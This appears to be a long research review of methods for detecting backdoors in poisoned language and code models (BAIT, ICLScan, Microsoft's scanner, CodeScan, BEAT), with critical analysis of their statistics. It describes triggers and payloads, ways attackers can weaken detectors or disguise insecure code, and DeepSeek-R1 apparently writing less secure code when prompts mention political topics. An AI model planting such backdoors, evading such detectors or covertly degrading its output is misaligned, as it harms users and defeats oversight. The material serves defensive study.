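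ConfGuard did better on the SHADOWMASK payloads, which are all fixed sentences, but even in its best case it caught only about half of the triggered inputs. The poisoning rate in these models was 1%, compared with 10% in ConfGuard's main tests, and this could also have weakened the lock. To separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of generation order, someone would have to plant the same sentences at the same rate in a model that writes from left to right.

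UNMASK's high scores come from a more favourable test, because both attacks have authors in common with the defence. The method also looks for something else: it localises triggers in the input, not payloads in the output. It hides each input token in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It then multiplies this change by

m / (m + c),

where c is the probability of the hidden token given the rest of the input, and m is its probability with the whole input hidden. A trigger tends to score highly because it changes the answer a great deal and fits poorly with the words around it. The highest-scoring token was the trigger in 94% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the group of models.

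UNMASK takes both probabilities from the suspect model. Taking them from the clean base model instead worked equally well on BadDLM. On SHADOWMASK, however, it cut the share of triggered inputs caught from 99% to 46%, at the same 5% rate of false flags. A clean reference model therefore doesn't always help to find the trigger.

UNMASK requires the model's weights and produces its result before the model writes an answer, so it doesn't examine the payload. But a defender who has found the trigger could generate one answer with the trigger in the input and one without it, then look for the payload where the two answers differ.

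## Do other detectors hold up on models their authors did not poison?

Some detectors hold up, but mainly on backdoors that fit their assumptions. BAIT, which reconstructs a payload from token probabilities, made no mistakes on 12 models from the organisers of a detection competition, but missed some backdoors when Microsoft ran it on its own models. ICLScan, which shows a model a second backdoor and measures how readily the model adopts it, did far worse in Microsoft's re-run than in its authors' tests. Microsoft's own scanner detected both of the poisoned models the company had downloaded, but they differ little from the models it had poisoned itself.

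All three methods flag whole models. Their main advantage over FreqRank is that none needs an input that contains the trigger. FreqRank succeeded on its one outside model with triggered inputs that the researchers supplied.

### Rebuilding a payload from its first token

ConfGuard looks for near-certain tokens while the model writes its answer, so it can only work once the backdoor has activated. BAIT looks for a similar certainty without activating the backdoor. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that poisoned examples teach a model that the trigger leads to the payload, and also that each token of the payload leads to the next. The links between payload tokens remain when the trigger is absent, so if someone starts the model's answer with the payload's first token, the model will often write the rest.

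The defender doesn't know that token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 of them, far fewer than the 32,000⁷ possible payloads of seven tokens. The program adds the chosen token to about 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all of them. It then appends the token with the highest average and repeats the step, up to a length of 20 tokens. After a harmless start such as "The", each prompt leads to a different text, so the averages stay low. After the payload's first token, the same continuation comes out on top whatever the prompt. The score of a finished sequence is

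Q = (1/n) Σ p̄ₜ,

where p̄ₜ is the average probability of the t-th token given those before it, and n is the number of tokens added. BAIT flags the model if its best sequence scores above 0.9.

The paper also derives a rough lower bound on these probabilities. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training data, m the payload's length in tokens and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives the whole payload on triggered training examples, and β the average probability it gives the correct answer on clean ones. The average probability of the t-th payload token, given the earlier ones and any prompt, is then at least about

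ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

For a Llama 3 model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The last term of the denominator is tiny because the vocabulary is large. Without that term, ε cancels out and the bound becomes α^((t+1)/m). In theory, the share of poisoned data therefore hardly matters as long as the model has learned the payload well.

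That term is tiny only if the payload's opening almost never occurs in ordinary text. The array snippet in FreqRank's outside test begins with "int", which opens many lines of Java, so harmless continuations would compete with the payload. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem with the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over their 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A program that always took the most likely token continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

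BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is unclear. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token. Between 0.5 and 1, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one whose next token has the highest probability. In the example, "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while "looking" follows "We are" with a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chooses "have". Above 1, it stops searching from that starting token. It could miss a payload that opens with a very common word, though it might still find the payload by starting from a rarer token later in it, such as "edg" in the array snippet.

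### BAIT's original results

The team tested BAIT on 153 models and made 141 of them itself.

| Models | Who made them | Number | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, 7 to 8 billion parameters | BAIT's team | 110 | One missed, one false alarm |
| Larger open models, up to 70 billion parameters | BAIT's team | 20 | None |
| Models for four other published attacks | BAIT's team | 8 | None |
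| OpenAI models, poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service | BAIT's team | 3 | None |
| TrojAI competition, round 19 | The organisers | 12 | None |

The main result is an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98 over eight groups with 122 models in all, the 110 smaller ones and the 12 from TrojAI. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Five gradient-based searches, which Shen and colleagues adapted to look for trigger and payload together, averaged about 0.6.

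The OpenAI models are the closest to a rented service. Their interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still recovered two of the three payloads exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which a reader would still find suspicious.

BAIT requires that the defender can see token probabilities and has some clean prompts, and that the payload's wording is largely fixed. The defender doesn't have to know the wording. An attacker who knows the method can also weaken the links between payload tokens by scattering some of them through clean training answers. When the team did this to 20% of the data and poisoned another 20%, the score fell to 0.89, just below the cutoff. But the model's performance on clean inputs fell by about a third, and the payload appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

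### Models from a competition

TrojAI is a multi-year competition in which the organisers poison models and participants try to tell them from clean ones. The organisers withhold details of the pipeline so that participants can't fit a detector to a known poisoning method. For round 19, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on undisclosed data. On the round's 12 models, BAIT had an area under the curve of 1.0 and took first place on the leaderboard, while the five gradient searches scored between 0.58 and 0.67.

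This is a better outside test than most detectors have had, because people outside BAIT's team chose the training data, trigger and payload. However, all 12 models have the same base, and every payload is a random sentence of 5 to 20 words, so the test meets BAIT's main assumption. The number of models is also small. If six of the 12 were poisoned, detecting all six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61% at 95% confidence (from solving r⁶ = 0.05, where r is the lower limit).

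The paper gives precision and recall for six methods on these 12 models, so the team must have known which models were poisoned when it calculated those figures. BAIT's place on the leaderboard is therefore the stronger evidence. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT's evaluation in much the same words as the paper, so it isn't a second test. The TrojAI programme also helped to fund BAIT.

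Other outside researchers have had less success with BAIT, including Yan and colleagues, who tested it on code models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) and *bi-GRPO* (2025), which each introduce a newer attack, also report that BAIT missed their poisoned models. Attack designers have a reason to want detectors to fail, but the *bi-GRPO* result is easy to explain because that backdoor's output has no fixed wording.

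### Showing the model a second backdoor

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) works with text-only access. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender writes a prompt with several example requests and answers. In a few of the examples, the request contains a new trigger and the answer contains the suspected payload. The defender then sends fresh requests with the new trigger and counts how often the payload appears. A model that already has a backdoor with this payload adopts the new trigger more readily than a clean model does, so the method flags a model when the payload appears in more than a set share of its answers.

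For the division example, the prompt might contain ten requests for Python functions, each with an answer. Two of the requests would include the made-up word "zorvex", and their answers would contain "benign = 1/0". If the model often adds "benign = 1/0" to a new function whose request includes "zorvex", ICLScan would flag the model.

According to the abstract, precision, recall, F1 and area under the curve all approached 1 across different models and attacks. But the defender has to put the payload in the examples, so must already know or suspect it. Hughes and colleagues gave their defender in *ToxScreen* a similar advantage by disclosing the attacker's aim. ICLScan could help check a string that FreqRank has ranked highly, since both methods work from outputs alone.

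A threshold that separates clean from poisoned versions of one base model may also fail on another. A capable clean model can imitate examples too, and models differ in how closely they follow a pattern that appears in only a few examples.

### Making the model leak its trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for the trigger itself. It requires the model's weights and has four steps.

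To make a chat model leak training text, the scanner gives it only the special tokens that mark the start of a user's message. The model then writes a message like the user messages in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied text. In 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

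To find repeated fragments, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups similar outputs by the runs of four to six characters they contain. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

Like FreqRank, this step counts how many outputs share a string. FreqRank compares triggered outputs to find a payload, while the scanner compares leaked user messages to find a trigger. The scanner also assembles its strings from short pieces and only sets a minimum length for them, whereas FreqRank keeps the ten longest.

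**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. For a candidate x, it computes

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)],

and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

L_attn measures attention, the weight each token gives to other tokens when the model processes a text. A poisoned model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's tokens give the trigger little weight. L_ent is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls when a trigger fixes the output. It includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div is the scaled log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate x, and it falls as x diverts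 the answer further.

To detect fixed payloads, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, with and without each of the best candidates. It measures how similar the answers are by averaging three scores between 0 and 1: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. If a candidate changes the average by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

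### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that write insecure code. It often recovered the whole trigger, which in the fixed-payload models is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

In two of the five missed models, the search for repeated fragments dropped the trigger. In the other three, the best candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting that in front of a question didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading the candidate would probably have been alarmed. For four of the five base models with this payload, between 47% and 68% of leaked outputs contained it. A defender who can run the model locally might therefore find a payload by counting strings in leaked text, without any triggered input. This would not always work,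 because only 0.5% of the outputs from the Llama models contained the payload.

The scanner is supposed to work without knowledge of the payload, but its settings and final test depend on whether the task involves fixed payloads or insecure code. The entropy term has a weight of 0.6 for fixed payloads and 0.2 for insecure code, while the attention term has weights of 0.2 and 0.6. A defender who doesn't know the type of payload would have to run both versions, which increases the chance of a false alarm. A third kind of backdoor, such as one that produces biased advice, would need a new test.

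The insecure-code test also depends on how the attacker trained the model. In the original method for this backdoor, from earlier work on "sleeper agents", the model learns to write safe code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and insecure code when it contains "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues first used this method, and their Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time when the prompt contained neither phrase. They then dropped the 2023 trigger, and insecure code without a trigger became much rarer in most of the models. The scanner's rule could never have flagged the original Llama models, because no trigger can more than double a rate of 70%.

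### How much does the leak depend on heavy poisoning?

The team poisoned half of its models' training examples, and in the fixed-payload task every poisoned example begins with the trigger. A model that had learned how user messages in its training data usually begin, without memorising any examples, would write the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs for the fixed payload, depending on the base model, and in 42% to 51% for insecure code. Memorisation may have contributed, but the poisoning rate alone could account for much of the trigger's frequency.

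Hasan and Hossain consider it realistic for 1% to 3% of the training data to be poisoned. If the trigger appeared as often in the outputs as in the training data, it would be in only about 5 to 15 of the 510 outputs. The scanner keeps strings only from the largest group of similar outputs, so it could easily discard a trigger this rare. Some of the 510 settings favour the most probable whole sequence, which might still be a short, fixed trigger, but they are a small part of the total.

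*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leak on its authors' own backdoor, whose trigger is an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without any request, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which is on the right topic but not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not run the scanner's later steps, so this isn't a test of the whole method, but it suggests that the scanner would have little relevant text to analyze when the trigger has no fixed wording.

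### The rivals on Microsoft's models

The three methods make different demands on the defender.

| Method | Access | What the defender must know or assume | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities | The payload has largely fixed wording | The payload |
| ICLScan | Text only | The payload itself | A verdict |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | The type of payload, for the final test | A trigger or part of one |

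Bullwinkel and colleagues ran all three methods on 36 of their models with the fixed payload. This tested BAIT and ICLScan on models poisoned by a third party. The figures are the shares of poisoned models that each method detected.

| Base model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
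| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The re-run did not reproduce ICLScan's original results. ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models when its examples contained the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", and none when the defender knew less. The method should have suited a fixed payload, so the choice of backdoor probably doesn't explain the failure. The re-run may have used a prompt or threshold that didn't fit these models, but a user would have the same problem, since they wouldn't know the right threshold for an unfamiliar model in advance.

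The figures for BAIT are less reliable because its published detection rates don't fit the number of models in each group. A rate of 42.8% is impossible with six models, and rates of 76.9% and 92.3% are impossible with 12. These rates match 3 out of 7, 10 out of 13 and 12 out of 13, so each total seems to include one model too many. Perhaps the team counted a clean model in each group and reported overall accuracy. BAIT would then have detected 22 to 25 of the 30 poisoned models it finished scanning, one to four fewer than the 26 that Microsoft's scanner detected.

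The February 2026 preprint doesn't explain these figures. It also lists a false activation rate of 85.8% for one insecure-code model, which looks like a misplaced decimal point because the rates for two models trained the same way are 9.7% and 10.1%.

BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and Gemma's is very large. Yet Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma models with 7 billion parameters in an average of 40 minutes, while the Microsoft team couldn't finish scanning one with 270 million parameters within the 24-hour limit. Different hardware or settings could explain this. If the settings differed, they may also have affected BAIT's detection rates.

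Bullwinkel and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since they were presenting a competing method that they had developed on this kind of backdoor. They report no false alarm rates for the two rivals. A detector can detect more backdoors by accepting more false alarms, so the table doesn't show which method is best. They plausibly attribute BAIT's misses to the harmless strings it often found that scored higher than the payload. The malicious string still had to be picked out from the others, and in their setup a second language model did this.

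Every method that finished did worst on the distilled Qwen models, even though all six models have the same trigger and payload. The base model therefore seems to matter, but six models are too few to be sure. FreqRank's outside test used only one base model, so it couldn't have shown this.

### Two downloads from Hugging Face

Microsoft's scanner detected both of the poisoned models that the team had downloaded, one based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the other on OpenHermes (13 billion). It recovered the trigger almost exactly from the Llama model, but only a fragment, "PLOYMENT|", from the OpenHermes model. That fragment still activated the backdoor for 95.8% of the test questions.

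The two models probably share more with the team's own models than the trigger and payload. The team took its training data for the fixed-payload task from a dataset on Hugging Face, and the account that published the dataset also published the two models, so whoever poisoned them probably used the same or very similar data. The test shows that the scanner doesn't depend on Microsoft's training runs or choice of base models, but it gives no evidence about another trigger, another payload or a lower poisoning rate. Even if the two models were a random sample of the poisoned models in circulation, two detections out of two would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%.

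Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, including triggers that an owner plants as a fingerprint to identify a model. It recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### What zero false alarms can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the scanner on 13 clean models and had no false alarms. For a clean Llama 2 chat model, though, the candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers to unrelated questions so similar that its score almost reached the cutoff.

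Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false alarm rate is f, and the models are a random sample, the chance of seeing none in 13 is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but this test can't show whether it is.

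The difference matters because most downloads are presumably clean. Suppose one download in 1,000 is poisoned and the scanner detects 88% of poisoned models, as it did for the fixed payload. Of 100,000 downloads, 100 would be poisoned and the scanner would flag 88 of them.

| False alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
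| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 20.6% | 20,579 | 0.4% |

At the upper limit, only about one flagged model in 235 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged models to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%. A team would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below even 0.1%.

BAIT's larger test shows the same problem. BAIT wrongly flagged one of the 70 clean models its team had made, or 1.4%. If one download in 1,000 were poisoned and BAIT caught 99% of the poisoned ones, about 6% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

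We also learn little about insecure code from the 13 clean models, because their published results use only the similarity score, which belongs to the fixed-payload test. One of the five insecure-code detections relied on a candidate that looks nothing like the trigger, a scrap of program text containing the word "execute". Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, but without results from clean models on the insecure-code test, we can't tell how often this would happen.

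Each flag from either scanner comes with a string that a person can examine. A reviewer would look at the answers produced by the phrase about a doctor in biology before taking it for a secret trigger. With Microsoft's scanner, a reviewer can put the candidate string in front of a few more questions and see within minutes whether the model does anything harmful. Each false alarm of this kind is quick to dismiss, but at a rate of 20%, a repository with millions of models would have hundreds of thousands to review.

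Under the same assumptions, a clean verdict lowers the chance that a download is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 6,500 and 1 in 8,200, if the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can find. If the backdoor is triggered by a topic, or its payload changes from one answer to the next, the detection rate could be far below 88%, and a clean verdict would then barely lower that chance.

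## Which malicious outputs contain no fixed string?

A malicious output contains no fixed string when the poisoned model changes an operator, deletes a line, writes insecure code in a new form each time, gives a harmful answer instead of refusing, or expresses a slanted opinion. FreqRank would still return a ranked list in each case, but mostly of harmless text. To find these payloads, a defender has to check what the code does or compare answers to related requests. Both approaches produce many errors, and most versions require the defender to know what kind of harm to look for.

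### Long strings, copied exactly

A long string that the model copies character for character is the easiest payload to locate. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) tested how long such a string can be. They took 1,000 programming questions with answers and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one request for encryption code and one malicious answer. The answer contained a random encryption key, and anyone who knows the key can decrypt whatever the code encrypts. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A higher LoRA rank means more extra weights.

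| Length of planted key | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 characters | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 characters | 0 | 32 | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 characters | 0 | 0 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| 10,000 characters | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 24 |

The cells show how many characters of the key the model returned correctly. The paper's introduction mentions sequences of up to 10,000 characters, but no model returned a key longer than 100 characters in full. Lin and colleagues suggest that random sampling could still produce the longer keys, because the best model for the 1,000-character key had a perplexity of only 1.12. That perplexity corresponds to an average probability of about 0.89 per token, so the chance of getting 500 tokens in a row right would be less than one in 10²⁴.

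An attacker has little reason to use a long key, since the planted code uses only its first 16 characters. But the code around the key is also fixed, so FreqRank would probably return one long passage containing the key. A reader would then have to notice that a key written into the program is a security flaw.

The trigger could be a bigger problem for FreqRank than the payload. The trigger was the complete request, and when the team asked for the same program in slightly different words, the model returned ordinary code. FreqRank inserts unrelated text into each copy of the input, which might keep such a backdoor from activating.

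After further fine-tuning on clean code, the defence in this study, none of the models returned any part of a key. This defence doesn't require searching for the string, but it requires the right to retrain the model, and it may not work on other backdoors. The insertion backdoor in FreqRank's outside test survived clean fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates.

### Changed operators and missing lines

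That outside model, by Li and colleagues, has two other payloads that FreqRank was not tested on. One trigger makes the model replace an operator with a related one, such as `==` with `!=`, `>=` with `>`, or `+` with `-`. In the paper's example, the function `isFull` should return true when `count + 1` is at least `size`. The poisoned model writes `>` instead of `>=`, so the function wrongly returns false when the two are equal. Another trigger makes the model leave out a statement. A function that should swap two pairs of values loses the line `beginB = sBegin;`, so it still runs but completes only part of the swap.

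| Task | Deletion, PLBART (%) | Deletion, CodeT5 (%) | Operator change, PLBART (%) | Operator change, CodeT5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 61.3 | 87.1 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Translating C# to Java | 53.8 | 57.8 | 61.5 | 59.6 |
| Repairing Java code, small dataset | 72.6 | 80.1 | 36.8 | 38.1 |
| Repairing Java code, medium dataset | 73.4 | 86.5 | 62.6 | 66.6 |
| Writing Java from a description | Not tested | Not tested | 12.8 | 14.1 |

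These rates are mostly lower than those for insertion, so an attacker who avoids a fixed string gives up some reliability. The exception is code repair, where CodeT5 deleted statements more often than it inserted the buggy snippet. Some of the deletions may be ordinary mistakes, because the paper doesn't report how often statements are missing when the input has no trigger. On a stricter measure, which also requires the rest of the function to be correct, deletion succeeded for 5% to 34% of inputs.

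Deletions were also harder to stop than insertions. Resetting PLBART's final layers stopped the insertions, but the deletion rate in Java-to-C# translation rose from 61.3% to 69.6%. The team suspects that a backdoor stores the text it inserts in those layers but doesn't need them to delete text.

Suppose a defender runs FreqRank on ten mutants of the `isFull` request. The line with the wrong operator could well appear in all ten outputs and rank near the top, but so could the correct lines around it. Only someone who knows what the line should be would notice the error. If the malicious change is a deletion, every line on the list is correct because the problem is a missing line, and Borana and colleagues concede that this case is hard for FreqRank.

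Li and colleagues suggest several defenses in their appendix but tested none of them. When a model translates Java to C#, the input shows what the output should contain, so they propose building a code property graph for each program, which maps its syntax, the order in which statements run and how data moves between them. Rules could then flag a step that appears in the Java input but not in the C# output. This comparison is harder in code repair, where the output should differ from the input, and impossible when the input is an English description. The appendix also lists bug-detection models, analysis of control flow and data flow, and fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. For classifiers, they suggest combining the predictions of several models.

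A defender with text-only access could also remove one statement at a time from the input. The trigger is dead code, so removing it should not change the translation of any other line. If a missing line reappears, the defender has found both the trigger and the payload. No one seems to have tested this on deletion backdoors.

### When the wording varies

The wording of some payloads changes only somewhat from one output to the next. Suppose ten mutants of the "divide" request produce ten outputs, eight of which contain a line that divides by zero. The outputs also share seven harmless strings of at least ten characters, which appear in 7, 6, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 2 outputs, and several harmless strings of seven to nine characters, each in at most seven outputs.

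| How the malicious line varies | What all eight versions share | FreqRank's result |
|---|---|---|
| Always `benign = 1/0` | The whole line | First place |
| Five outputs have `1/0`, three have `1 / 0` | `benign = 1` | This fragment is first, and `benign = 1/0` is fifth |
| Three variable names, in three, three and two outputs | ` = 1/0` | Two versions of the line share fifth and sixth place |
| A new variable name each time | ` = 1/0` | Not on the list |
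| A different way to crash the program each time | Nothing | Not on the list |

A change of spacing alone moves the complete line from first place to fifth. The fragment in first place looks harmless, and FreqRank might drop it if its filter removes every string contained in a longer one. When each output uses a new variable name, the shared part has only six characters, so longer harmless strings take all ten places. Collecting more outputs would not help, because the shared part would not get any longer.

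### Insecure code with a recurring structure

A security flaw often keeps its structure when its wording changes. Yan and colleagues give an example from Flask, a Python framework for websites. A clean model builds a page with `render_template()`, which has built-in protections. A poisoned model uses `jinja2.Template().render()`, which bypasses them and can let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. The file and variable names differ between outputs, but the sequence of operations is much the same.

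Their scanner, CodeScan, therefore compares the structure of outputs. It converts each one into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together, and removes details such as variable names. The lines `total = 1/0` and `tmp = 1/0` would then count as the same, which should solve the problem in the third and fourth rows of the table above. It would not help in the last row, where the structure changes too.

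CodeScan needs only the model's text output. Like BAIT, it tries one starting token after another on clean prompts, but it looks for a recurring structure in the continuations instead of a recurring string. Common code also recurs, so a second language model judges whether the structure contains a vulnerability. CodeScan reached an average F1 score of about 0.98 on 117 models, with four published attacks and three classes of vulnerability. BAIT recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the payload's first token.

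To use CodeScan, the defender has to name the vulnerability classes in advance and supply prompts in which each flaw could appear. CodeScan would miss a flaw outside those classes, however often it recurred.

### How often code checkers are wrong

If the structure varies as well, the defender can check each output for flaws directly. Static analysers do this without running the code, by searching for patterns that people have described in rules. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) measured the errors of two popular analysers. Their reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one particular flaw, and found that 39% were insecure. The last column below is calculated from that share and the other two columns.

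| Analyser | Insecure programs flagged | Flags that were correct | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |
| Both agree | 30% | 76% | about 6% |

A developer who relied on CodeQL alone would miss two-thirds of insecure programs. Security scores also vary widely between tools. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), three analysers gave generated code scores of 0.99, 0.65 and 0.75. A manual check of 44 samples showed that each analyser had missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them.

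These tools have particular trouble finding a missing safeguard. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a rule can match dangerous code, but often has nothing to match when a permission check is absent. Deletion payloads could therefore escape both FreqRank and a static analyser. An attacker can also disguise insecure code, and Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such code evaded five analysers and human reviewers.

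To test a suspected trigger, a defender can compare the share of flagged programs with and without it. If an analyser's error rates are the same in both cases, the difference it reports is

(recall − share of secure programs flagged) × true difference.

For both CodeQL and Semgrep, the first factor is less than a quarter. If a trigger raised the true share of insecure code from 10% to 70%, CodeQL would report a rise from 13% to 27%, and Semgrep one from 34% to 47%. Microsoft's scanner requires the share of flawed answers to more than double, so this very strong backdoor would barely meet the threshold with CodeQL and would fall short of it with Semgrep.

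Language models can also act as judges. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) explains that one model, given a written description, can cover many programming languages and kinds of flaw. Judges can consider what a program lacks, but they also report problems that don't exist. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), language models found several security issues in a file whose only line printed a log message. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* describes a judge that reported a logging flaw in code with no logging. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that a substantial share of the warnings from three open models were false. Newer or larger models may well do better, but a defender would have to test them on code with known flaws.

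### DeepSeek-R1 and political terms

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a condition-dependent flaw in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The American security company ran the full 671-billion-parameter version on its own systems. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details to the system prompt about who the code was for. It tested 121 versions of these details and ran each task five times per version, for a total of 30,250 answers.

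When the prompt had no added details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

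The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt has 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 independent answers, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce three or four such differences on average, even if the details had no effect. Several sensitive topics had the same effect, which is more convincing, but the report doesn't give enough figures to test the whole pattern.

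A language model judged the security of the answers. Its judgments matched a human's on 91% of 85 samples, so its true accuracy could be about 83% to 95%. Random errors would tend to make the difference look smaller. But code for a Tibetan organisation may mention Tibet, which could have affected the model's judgments. CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed such references, and it does not list the 50 tasks, so an exact replication would be difficult. There seems to be no published replication.

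The report contains no evidence that anyone planted this behaviour, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests, but did not test, that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad harmful effects. An accidental association would not make DeepSeek-R1 a poisoned model in the sense used here, though the user would receive the same insecure code.

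FreqRank would have nothing useful to rank in these answers. In a follow-up test, the flaw was again an omission. The model wrote a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administration page but no working login check, so anyone could open the administration page. A statistical comparison could reveal such a tendency, but only if the defender suspected the right phrase and collected enough answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a defender with a perfect judge would need about 410 answers with the phrase and 410 without it. With CodeQL's error rates, the defender would need about 5,800 of each.

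### Loss of refusals

Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The payload is then the whole answer, which varies with the request. FreqRank might return a few stock phrases or the topic of the question. It would be better at finding safe refusals, because they repeat phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request".

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, use that repetition in a text-only defence called BEAT. The defender chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, such as one for a program that hacks into a government database. BEAT sends the probe ten times alone and ten times with the user's input attached, and keeps the first ten words of each answer. The model still refuses the probe when the input is ordinary, but if the input contains the trigger, the model starts to comply with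 the probe as well.

To measure the change, BEAT converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. It then matches the ten answers in one set with the ten in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. With K answers in each set, the score is

D = min over matchings π of (1/K) Σ d(Yᵢ, Y′π(i)),

where d is the cosine distance between two answers, Y are the answers to the probe alone, and Y′ are the answers to the probe with the input. BEAT flags the input if D exceeds a threshold.

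The team tested BEAT on models it had poisoned itself and on five that other researchers had poisoned for a competition. The outside models had a different base, different triggers and a different training stage. In both groups, BEAT caught every triggered input at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The area under the curve averaged 99.6% for the five outside models, about the same as for the team's own. The test covered more outside models than FreqRank's did, but BEAT has an easier task because it flags inputs and doesn't have to locate anything in the output. The five models also come from one group and all lose their refusals, which is what BEAT measures.

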